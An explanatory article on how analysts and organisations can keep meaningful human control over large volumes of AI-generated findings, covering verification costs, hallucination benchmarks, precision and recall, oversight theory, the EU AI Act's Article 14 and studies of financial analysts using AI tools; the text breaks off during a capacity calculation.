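# Keeping human control over large volumes of generative AI output

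## Why large amounts of fluent AI text are hard to use

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or data analysis on request. Most text generators are large language models, programs that learn to continue a passage plausibly from enormous collections of writing. Companies, government agencies and research groups give these models documents or data and ask what is in them. The answer often comes as a list of findings. A finding is one item of output that makes a claim a reader might act on, such as that a supplier has missed a debt payment or that two sets of accounts disagree. A model can write hundreds of findings in an hour. Someone then has to work out which are right and which are worth acting on, and that person is usually accountable for the result.

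### What analysts do

Research on intelligence analysts offers a useful description of this work. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) presents a model with two loops, which Pirolli developed with Stuart Card. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for material, filters it, reads it and extracts the useful parts. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds an explanation, checks it against the evidence and revises it until it fits. A new document can suggest an explanation, and an explanation sends the analyst back to look for documents that would disprove it. The final product is a briefing or a report.

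For the same project, Susan Hutchins, Pirolli and Card interviewed ten military analysts, who had about ten years' experience on average. The analysts sifted, combined and summarised information for others to act on, and didn't typically make decisions themselves. They found the work hard because of the time pressure, the mental load and the need to judge which information to trust and how much weight to give it. Ten interviews is a small sample, and the first six officers' experience was mostly with short-range tactical questions, but little of the job the analysts described is specific to intelligence work.

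Pirolli wanted tools that would help analysts get through more useful material per hour. Language models do that, but they also take over part of the analyst's foraging loop. *VisPile* (Coscia and Endert, 2025) describes a tool, built with members of the US intelligence community, in which a model searches, summarises and extracts facts from several hundred news reports. Coscia and Endert called this a fundamental shift, because gathering facts and evidence had traditionally been the analyst's own mental work. Analysts who read the reports themselves also learn, without trying to, how good each source is and what else it contains, while those who start from finished findings have to recover that knowledge separately or do without it.

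### Attention as the scarce resource

The economist Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in a 1971 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon illustrated this with a neighbour's pair of rabbits, since a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. He added that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time spent reading it.

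Simon also drew a design rule from this. A computer or a new department lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A generative AI model that reads a thousand reports and returns one dependable page meets this condition. If readers have to reopen the reports before relying on the page, most of the saving is lost. If the model returns two thousand findings instead, the organisation may end up with more to read than it can manage.

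### Why good writing stopped being a good sign

Readers have long used the quality of writing to decide what deserves their attention. A well-organised, detailed memo used to take time and some command of the subject, so polish, length and detail were evidence that the author had both. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which good and bad producers send different signals because the good signal would take bad producers more effort than it is worth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that language models have ended this equilibrium. People can now produce professional prose with almost no effort, whether or not anyone involved understands the subject.

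Evidence for this comes from two different settings. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) compared applications on an online job platform from before and after language models became available. Before, workers who put more effort into an application sent employers a stronger signal in their written proposals. Among applications that workers wrote with the platform's AI tool, more effort was associated with a weaker signal, although the average signal was higher at every level of effort. The earlier signal was modest, since more than three quarters of the earlier applications with usable timings took under two minutes.

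Scientific manuscripts with more complex writing usually do better in peer review, but *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) studied three archives and found the opposite for manuscripts written with a model's help. The result held after the researchers controlled for field and month, though they could not rule out every other explanation. Perhaps authors with weaker work rely on models more. Whatever the reason, someone who wants to sort papers by their prose faces much the same problem.

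The habit of trusting good prose also has a psychological side, which is harder to drop. People tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to take in, which was sensible as long as ease went with truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which participants read true and false statements in either black or yellow on a white background. They judged the yellow statements, which were hard to read, true about as often as chance would give, and the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation, according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that people have learned over time to associate ease with truth.

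The print-colour experiment was far removed from an analyst's work, but newer research tests AI text itself. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, 81 participants judged fluent fabrications and accurate text without any added cue about sources. The fabrications scored 6.28 on average and the accurate passages 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that reading carefully and going by feel is a poor way to tell the two apart, though a null result from 81 people doesn't prove that nobody can. Expert peer reviewers can miss fabrications too. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that a model had probably invented.

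The problem gets worse when text passes through a chain of models. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed text repeatedly from one AI model to another, then asked people to rate the original and final versions. For a text that was carefully hedged at the start, the credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 and the trust rating from 3.56 to 4.30. Participants also found the final version's level of confidence more appropriate, though it contained no new evidence. The effect on what people said they would do was weaker, so the ratings may overstate the practical harm. They still matter for analysts, whose product is largely a judgement about what to believe. The related tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny is called automation bias.

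### Cheap to write, expensive to check

If readers can tell little about a finding's quality from how it looks, someone has to check the finding itself, which can take far longer than generating it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a model may produce a literature review or a data analysis within moments, while establishing whether it is reliable may require reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. This checking takes just as long when the claim turns out to be sound.

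The length of a text is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may need only a quick read. Checking time also depends heavily on the reader's expertise, since a novice may need days to assess a claim that an expert can assess in minutes.

Naito adds that readers of a model's output must first work out whether a passage reports a fact, draws an inference, gives an opinion or states the result of a calculation, because each calls for a different test. Reading a thermometer doesn't require this step, because the reader already knows that the number is a temperature. Naito does not expect the need for this step to decrease as models become more accurate, since general-purpose models will still produce all four kinds of statement. The argument is theoretical, but it will be familiar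 to anyone who has tried to fact-check a confidently worded paragraph that mixes the four.

Some kinds of output are easy to check. A reviewer can search a source for a quotation, recompute a total from the original table or run a program against its tests. In mathematics, a proof checker, a program that tests every logical step, can confirm a long argument without anyone reading it. Naito leaves such domains out of his analysis for this reason. Even in these domains, people still have some work to do. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that a formal check establishes that a proof follows from the statement somebody encoded, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the encoded statement is the intended problem. They also report that mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long AI-generated manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow,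 when the company released more than 700 further manuscripts across 372 families of problems. These were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

### How often models still guess

A benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis bears on whether better models will make most of this checking unnecessary. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and penalises wrong guesses but not "I don't know". One of its measures, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread.

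Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the benchmark, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, a model with a 59% rate answers about 24 wrongly, while a model with a 4% rate answers fewer than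 two wrongly, so the reader can see most of its gaps.

GPT-6.2 Astra got the second-highest share of questions right on the same benchmark, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Its wrong answers can be easy to miss, because a reviewer who has seen a long run of correct ones has reason to check less carefully.

The benchmark tests memory, without search tools or documents, so the 59% can't be assumed to hold for a system that works from an analyst's own files. Models have also improved quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, though these figures come from an earlier version of the question set and are not directly comparable with the present ones. In the same September results, GPT-5.6 Sol still led every model for the quality of its presentation in a separate test of office work. The models that guess least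 are also not always widely available. When Carbon appeared in late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted that only selected users could get it.

### False, unimportant and repeated findings

Even if a model never produced a false finding, unimportant and repeated findings would still waste an analyst's time. For example, a team monitoring a manufacturer's suppliers might receive a false report of a missed debt payment, a true but unimportant report that a supplier has moved its head office across the street, and six differently worded reports of the same port strike.

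Checking a finding against the evidence shows whether it is false, but not whether it is important, because importance depends on what the reader is trying to decide. Judging importance has always been a large part of an analyst's job; one definition of analysis that Pirolli's report quotes includes "sorting out the significant from the insignificant". More accurate models may add to this work because they produce more acceptable output, and Naito observes that every output a reviewer accepts can require a response, such as a letter or a software fix.

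Repetition makes a statement easier to process, which leads people to judge it truer. Six findings about the same strike can therefore feel like six pieces of evidence. Coscia and Endert's tool merges repeated facts and counts how many documents support each one, as a rough sign of trustworthiness. This is reasonable when the documents are independent, but not when one model has restated the same news report six times. Celik and Al-Hashimi give a similar warning about claims that circulate inside a closed argument without outside support.

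### Base rate, precision and recall

Suppose a model produces 100 findings and 10 of them matter. The base rate, the share of items that matter before filtering, is 10%. (The term can also refer to the share of items that are wrong.) A filter then selects 20 findings for a person to read, and 8 of those matter. Its precision, the share of selected items that matter, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of all items that matter that it selected, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The reader has 80 fewer findings to read but misses two that matter, probably without knowing it.

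Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the filter. The filter in the example let through 12 of the 90 findings that did not matter. If only 2 findings in 100 had mattered, the same filter would have let through about 13 useless findings and one or two useful ones, so its precision would have dropped to roughly 11%.

In a larger example, also invented, a team of five analysts receives 2,000 AI-generated findings a week, of which 40 matter, a base rate of two in a hundred. The other 1,960 are false, unimportant or repeated, but they read just as well. Each finding takes 15 minutes to check, and each analyst has 25 hours a week for checking. An analyst who takes the findings in random order will meet one that matters about once in every fifty, so finding each one takes about 12.5 hours, or half the analyst's checking time for the week.

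## What it means for an analyst to be in control

An analyst who needs half a week's checking time to find one item that matters will soon want a filter. The filter will then determine most of what the analyst reads, but someone must still sign the briefing. Philosophers and engineers have studied the difference between controlling a result and merely signing off on it, mostly for machines that can kill. They call this kind of control "meaningful human control". It requires that a system respond to human reasons and that someone who can understand and influence the system be responsible for the outcome.

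### From weapons to other systems

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics doubted that such weapons could tell civilians from combatants, and worried that courts might have nobody they could fairly hold responsible for an unlawful killing, a problem known as a responsibility gap. Some also thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies.

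Governments and scholars broadly agree on the ideal of meaningful human control, but Liu and Xu report that they have no common definition of it, and the United States has criticised the term as subjective. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks why anyone needs the word "meaningful" when "control" might do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a good reason for it. A person can be "in the loop", so that the system cannot proceed without them, and still control very little. Their example is an operator who pushes a button whenever a light comes on, which helps to cause the result, but who has neither the information nor the options to change it. An analyst who clicks "approve" on each finding as it appears may be in much the same position.

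*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) notes that the term has since spread to many other fields. These include medical diagnosis and social media moderation, where the system mainly produces judgements rather than physical actions.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Severe agoraphobia can stop someone from going out to help a person in the street even when they accept that they have every reason to, so their way of deciding doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has chosen that way of deciding, so they can't blame the coin afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the way its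 users decide, and ask whether the people and the machine together meet similar conditions.

They call their version of the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour has to vary with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on those reasons. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer uses some method to find out whether there are children at a target. The method tracks the fact if it would report children when they were there and not when they were absent. It may make some errors, but this has to hold across a reasonable range of circumstances, including ones that have not come up yet.

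A system can give good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and also got new pictures right. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A filter for findings can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the five analysts with 2,000 findings a week monitor a manufacturer's suppliers and want to know which ones might stop delivering. If the important findings in past weeks happened to be long and mention money, a filter trained on them may select long findings that mention money. It would have excellent precision and recall on similar weeks, but could discard a two-line report of a factory fire.

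Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, the designers' or the legislators', and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can be in full control of it, which is why the commander is culpable. In an office, conflicts between people's reasons are usually milder. The analysts' manager may want a list short enough to finish by Friday, while the head of purchasing wants to hear about every supplier in trouble. A filter can't fully serve both, so somebody has to decide which takes priority.

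Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which everyone means well but nobody meets this condition. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The same thing can easily happen in an analytic team, for instance if the software supplier's engineers know that the model performs badly on Polish documents but the analyst who signs the briefing does not.

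People can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off, or have others check, whether the aircraft's automatic systems will allow the pilot to do what the job requires, and the designers should make that check possible. An analyst should likewise find out what a filter discards before relying on it, which is very difficult if the supplier hides the discarded items.

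### Control without reading everything

If control meant looking at every finding, few teams that use generative AI at scale could have it. In a similar dispute about weapons, some scholars insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space. They doubt, however, that requiring commanders to follow a procedure makes them able to judge everything it covers. A general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators were trained.

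van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a problem arises, from real-time control. Prior control leaves more time to think, but the people who exercise it know less about the eventual situation. Real-time control has the opposite strengths, and they recommend a combination.

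Devitt proposes a form of prior control for systems that are too fast, too slow or too numerous for people to follow. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first study the system in training and simulation, slowing fast systems down to work through each decision. They would then record what the system may do. The proposal is philosophical and leaves the legal details open.

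The idea suits analysis rather well. Before using a filter, the team could read a sample of findings at normal speed, compare what the filter would keep and drop, and agree on written rules. The analysts would then use real-time control on the findings that reach them. On this view, they can be in control of 2,000 findings without reading them all, as long as they understand the rules and know how well the filter applies them. But rules go out of date, and one written when the team's main worry was debt may be a poor guide once the main worry is a port strike.

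### Four properties of a controlled system

Tracking and tracing are still rather abstract for someone choosing software or assigning work. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four properties concrete enough for auditing a working team. The group, which includes engineers, philosophers and designers, used structured brainstorming and illustrated the result with two scenarios, an automated car and a system that scores video interviews with job applicants. They did not test the properties on working systems. In their view, a system that completely lacks any one of the four is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee it.

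A controlled system first needs a stated domain of use. Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and weather in which the automation is meant to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what the system ought and ought not to do, since a tool can have uses it shouldn't be put to, as when a hammer is used as a weapon. For the hiring system, the statement might cover the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how they present themselves. For the supplier team, it would specify which documents, languages and dates the model covers, and which question the findings are meant to answer. It should also rule out some uses, such as compiling files on the suppliers' individual employees. A model that extracts facts from news reports could easily do this, though perhaps nobody intended it when the company bought the model. People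 will disagree about the moral limits, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries to stay blurred. They also want people to be free to conclude that a task is unsuitable for AI.

The people and the system also need compatible representations, which are sufficiently similar pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A car is dangerous if the driver believes that the car is in control while its software treats the driver as being in control. In hiring, "creativity" or "teamwork" may mean one thing in the software and another to the employer. Analysts have the same problem with words such as "material" and "recent", and with gaps in the output. If a week's output contains nothing about a supplier, an analyst may conclude that the supplier is fine when the model had no documents about it. A system that listed the suppliers for which it had found no documents would prevent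 that mistake. Compatibility also requires designers to allow for people's limits, including how much they can read attentively.

For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems: ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility. People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and should answer only for what they have authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off the software's recommendations has authority without much ability. In the supplier team, an analyst has time to check 100 findings a week, so a job description that makes this analyst answerable for all 2,000 breaks the rule. An analyst can also lack authority, for example when they see that a whole category of findings is useless but have no right to change the filter or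 postpone the briefing.

Finally, there should be explicit links between what the system does and the people responsible. The forward link holds when people who make a decision about the system know that they are responsible for its consequences, even if software carries it out. The backward link lets someone trace an outcome to the human decisions that led to it, which requires records. Suppose the filter discarded the report of the factory fire because somebody had set a minimum length of 100 words. With the backward link, an investigator could find that person and their reasons. The forward link would have required that person to realise, when they set the minimum, that they were deciding what their colleagues would never see. Many such decisions look like ordinary software settings, so people can easily overlook their responsibility for them. Responsibility is even harder to recognise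 when several people and programs contribute to one result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that they may be asking for more here than the original tracing condition did.

### AI inside ordinary tools

All four properties are harder to achieve when analysts do not realise that they are using AI, as can happen with AI-infused systems, which are ordinary tools with AI built in. Devitt uses the term for Lattice, a military decision-support product that the company Anduril advertises as turning "data into information, information into decisions, and decisions into actions". More mundane examples are found in offices, where a search box may rank documents by a model's estimate of relevance, an inbox may put some messages first, and a document viewer may open a long contract with a summary.

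With a chatbot, the analyst at least asks for an answer and knows where it came from. With an AI-infused tool, the analyst may see ten search results and assume they are all there is, or read a summary without noticing that it leaves out a clause. There may be no written domain of use, because nobody thought of the purchase as an AI project. An update can also change what the tool selects from one week to the next. A team that wants to meet the standard therefore has to list the tools it already uses and find out where a model selects, orders or rewrites material. It can then compare the results with a plain keyword search or a list sorted by date.

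### Does information need this kind of control?

An obvious objection to applying all this to analysis is that a human already seems to be in control. An autonomous weapon fires and an automated car brakes, but a list of findings does nothing until someone reads it, and the reader can ignore any item.

The weapons literature itself gives some reason to doubt this. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that the output of software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may well lead people further down the chain to use force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition covers methods of forming beliefs, such as how to find out whether children are at a target. A person who relies on such a method can decide freely and responsibly and still attack the wrong building.

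*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines an older example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The operators made the decision themselves, but incomplete information from the instruments made the wrong action look sensible. The case involves no AI, and the operators were facing many alarms at once, so it shows only that control over the final step can be of little use when the information behind it is poor.

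An analyst can accept or reject only the generated findings that the filter leaves on the list. The way a model frames a finding also limits the analyst's control, but more subtly. From the same letter, a model could report that a supplier "missed a payment" or that it "disputes an invoice", and the two findings would lead the analyst to pursue different questions.

Van Diggelen and colleagues go further and exclude any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. They do allow machines to carry out moral decisions that people have made in advance, and they accept that experts must judge where the boundary lies. Taken literally, the exclusion would forbid using a model even to rank the evidence for a moral decision, and might forbid using a search engine too. That seems too strict for analytic work. A more workable requirement is that people choose the selection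 criteria and can inspect what those criteria exclude.

The objection is partly right. An analyst usually has time to open a source, ask a colleague or wait a day, which the operator of an air-defence system does not. The decision-maker also receives other information, which may correct a bad finding before it does harm. The stakes also vary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to protect human control where basic rights such as life, freedom and privacy are at stake, and a report that a supplier has moved its head office across the street hardly affects those rights. Applying the full standard to every such item would be a waste of effort.

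Analysts mostly inform other people's decisions, so they should answer for the evidence and how they selected it, while the person who acts on the briefing answers for the action. That person needs to know how the evidence was selected, or nobody will answer for how the selection affected the decision.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a system can count as high-risk even if it does not act on its own. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses. In each of these, the output may be only an assessment for a person to use.

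Article 14 deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the 2021 draft as requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to understand it, avoid relying on it too much (automation bias) and override it. The draft therefore covered both their power to veto and their ability to use it well.

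These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the three above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

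A bank's analysts who use AI to assess people's loan applications should therefore prepare for Article 14, but it probably doesn't apply to the supplier team's work. Under a weaker but much broader duty, organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. Before the 2026 amendment, they had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

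### How oversight can protect the wrong party

Green's main argument is that policies prescribing human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they expect of people with the research on what people can do. The evidence suggested that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies assign to them. If so, a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without improving it. The agency can shift responsibility to the overseer, and the vendor can shift it to the agency, so neither has to defend the choice of the tool.

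Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification. The evidence behind his argument predates today's generative models and concerns government decisions, many of them about individual people. It also does not prove that reviewers with more time, better tools and real authority would perform as poorly as those studied. Still, an organisation that cites its reviewers as a safeguard should know how often they catch an error, and many would struggle to give a figure. A private company has no public review, but it can give someone outside the project the power to reject a tool.

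Elish calls the person nearest to an automated system its "moral crumple zone". When something goes wrong, that person absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After Three Mile Island, press coverage concentrated on operator error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators did make serious mistakes, but managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging, and nothing in the control room showed that a maintenance worker had left an important valve closed two days earlier.

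An analyst who signs a briefing based on AI output can end up in a similar position. The model's supplier may warn in its terms that the output can contain errors, and a manager may have decided how many findings the team receives, but the analyst's name is on the document. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that if a system's design gives people too little time or information for a decision, the task is impossible and they become scapegoats for the system's faults. The right to refuse to sign helps only if the analyst can use it without damaging their career. A more modest protection is to state in the briefing which findings a person checked and how thoroughly, so that the signature covers only that work.

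## Finding out whether there is more output than people can check

A model can add more sources, charts and arguments to a briefing, so the briefing can look better even in a week when nobody had time to check it properly. Readers can't tell from the additions how many hours went into checking them. A large study of financial analysts suggests how the conclusions may be affected.

### Richer reports and worse forecasts

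Brokerage analysts publish reports on companies, usually with a forecast of earnings per share. Researchers can score these forecasts once the companies announce the real figures. Many of these analysts use FactSet, which sells access to financial databases. In December 2023 FactSet launched Mercury, a generative AI tool that answers plain-language questions using those databases and produces charts and presentations. Existing subscribers could use it at no extra cost.

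Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined 46,853 pairs of a report and a company (some reports cover several companies) from January 2022 to October 2024. They measured how reports citing FactSet changed after the launch and subtracted the change in other reports over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). The subtraction removes any change common to all reports, such as a shared increase in length. They also accounted for lasting differences between analysts and for whatever happened to each company and brokerage in a given year.

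A language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two students checked a sample of 198 passages. On the stricter reading of their answers, the model had missed or misread about 3% of the sources, 11% of the topics and 9% of the methods. After the launch, the number of sources in the FactSet reports rose by 26% relative to the other reports, the number of topics by 24% and the number of methods by 21%. The FactSet reports were also about three percentage points more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

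However, the forecasts became less accurate. Xue and colleagues compared each forecast's error with the median error of forecasts for the same company over the previous 90 days, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of those errors. On this scale, the accuracy of the FactSet reports fell by 0.157 relative to the others, about a third of the 0.435 by which the average forecast in the sample beat the median. The estimated decline was larger, at 0.184, with stricter monthly controls, but it was 0.097 and only weakly significant when the model allowed for each analyst's usual accuracy on each company.

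Busy analysts accounted for most of the loss. Those who followed more companies than the median lost 0.174, while those who followed fewer had no measurable loss. Small teams lost 0.191, and analysts who revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day lost 0.205. For larger teams and quieter days, the change was small enough to be due to chance. The differences between busy and less busy analysts are less certain than they may appear, because only the one for number of companies passes the usual 5% threshold, even though the tests looked only for a difference in the expected direction.

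### Did the tool cause the fall?

One possible explanation is that Mercury supplied bad information. To test this, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast the same earnings. Its inputs were the positive and negative signals in each report, the company's past figures and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model was slightly more accurate than the human analysts, and its accuracy on FactSet reports did not fall after the launch.

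The random forest did not do worse, which suggests that the reports had not become misleading. This isn't conclusive, because the model could have relied mainly on the past figures and the other forecasts, and its training data included reports from later dates than some of those in the test. But a separate check found that the signals in the reports predicted later earnings just as well as before. The signals in a report did conflict more often, though, and reports with more conflict tended to have less accurate forecasts. It seems likely that the information was still good but that busy people had trouble reconciling the conflicting signals.

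The researchers also ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis for three competing data services, Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ, as if each had launched Mercury on the same day. Reports citing the competitors neither became richer nor lost accuracy, so a general improvement in data services is unlikely to explain the results. Haste probably does not fully explain the loss of accuracy either, since accuracy fell no more in reports published soon after an earnings announcement.

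The main weakness is that Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether its author had used Mercury. Some authors probably cited FactSet only for an ordinary table, and some in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT. AI-detection software found somewhat more AI-like writing in reports that cited FactSet after the launch, but the evidence was weak. FactSet had more than 50 clients in a preview programme for its AI products by the end of its 2024 financial year, but it is unclear how many of the 21 brokerages in the sample were among them.

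Xue and colleagues argue that such misclassification would hide part of the effect, so the true loss may be larger. This is reasonable if the errors are random. But the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, and analysts chose when to cite it. If they turned to it mostly when short of time, time pressure could explain some of the loss. The study is good evidence that richer reports can come with worse judgements, but weaker evidence about Mercury's own effect.

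### Studies in which AI helped

Other research has found that AI improves forecasts. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping. *AI-powered Analysts* found that forecasts were more accurate at brokerages that had integrated AI more fully, partly because AI reduced the effects of tiredness and excessive optimism.

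These findings can be compatible with a loss at FactSet's customers, because tools affect an analyst's workload differently. Xue and colleagues suggest that people mostly use ChatGPT for routine jobs such as summarising, which leaves them more time to think, whereas Mercury gives them more data to consider. This fits Herbert Simon's rule that a computer should give out less information than it takes in.

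The amount of use may also matter. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* found an inverted U, in which moderate use of AI made analysts' forecasts more accurate and excessive reliance weakened the benefit. A tool that helps an analyst with ten companies and an hour to spare may worsen the forecasts of a colleague with thirty companies. This is still a conjecture, and a proper test would give the same analysts both kinds of tool under light and heavy workloads.

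Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, point out that the difficulty may shift from processing information to evaluating a model's analysis of it. They studied GPT's own earnings forecasts and found that its quantitative reasoning varied substantially across contexts. A user therefore can't rely on the same level of checking everywhere.

An earlier, much smaller study recorded how people experience this evaluation. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) asked 15 spreadsheet users to bring their own problem, such as choosing a flat or analysing bike-hire journeys. A researcher typed their questions into Microsoft's Bing Chat, and the participants commented on the answers. One participant had expected a table and felt overloaded by the text. Another wanted a short piece of code and had to ask several times before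 Bing Chat cut it from 15 lines to three.

Some participants also found checking a burden. One said that verifying every citation might take longer than finding the sources, and another wanted to verify everything but did not always find it feasible. But one participant found a single answer less messy than a page of search results.

The researchers had chosen Bing Chat's wordier "creative" mode to give participants more to discuss, which partly explains the long answers. The study also had only 15 participants, too few to show how common the problem is. But it does show that one long answer can be too much for someone, so counting answers is not enough to measure the work they create.

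### Volume, time and capacity

Naito combines the number of items and the work each one takes in a simple constraint. V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs for one item at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available at that depth. Thorough review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

The review load is V × L, and the coverage ratio is C divided by the review load. If the ratio is below 1, reviewers have to skip or skim some items.

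The invented team of five analysts who monitor a manufacturer's suppliers has 125 hours a week for checking. Suppose it received 400 findings a week at first, before the number rose to 2,000. Checking these 400 at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, so the coverage ratio is 1.25 and the team has 25 hours to spare.

Naito divides L into three tasks. The reviewer classifies the statement, for instance as a reported fact or an inference, then judges it by the standard for that kind of statement, and responds if the finding matters. In the supplier team, a response might be a call to the supplier or a note to the purchasing department. If 2% of findings matter and a response takes 50 minutes, responding adds an average of one minute per finding. The 15 minutes might then consist of two minutes to classify, twelve to judge and one to respond.

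Separating judging from classifying is useful because a better model affects each task differently. Judging may become quicker, though partly because reviewers check less carefully when errors are rare. Classifying is still necessary and may take longer when reviewers don't know where a statement came from and have to rely on its wording, although nobody has measured this effect.

A better model can increase the time a team spends responding, because more of its findings deserve a response. If that share rose from 2% to 10%, the average time spent responding would rise from one minute per finding to five. The total time per finding would rise to 19 minutes, so the same 400 findings would take nearly 127 hours, more than the team has.

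### When a growing load overtakes the team

Even a team with time to spare may not keep it for long. Suppose the supplier team's load grows by 3% a month. This could happen if the number of findings grew by 2% and the time for each by 1%, since 1.02 × 1.01 is about 1.03. After t months the weekly load is 100 × 1.03ᵗ hours. It reaches the team's capacity when

100 × 1.03ᵗ = 125, or 1.03ᵗ = 1.25.

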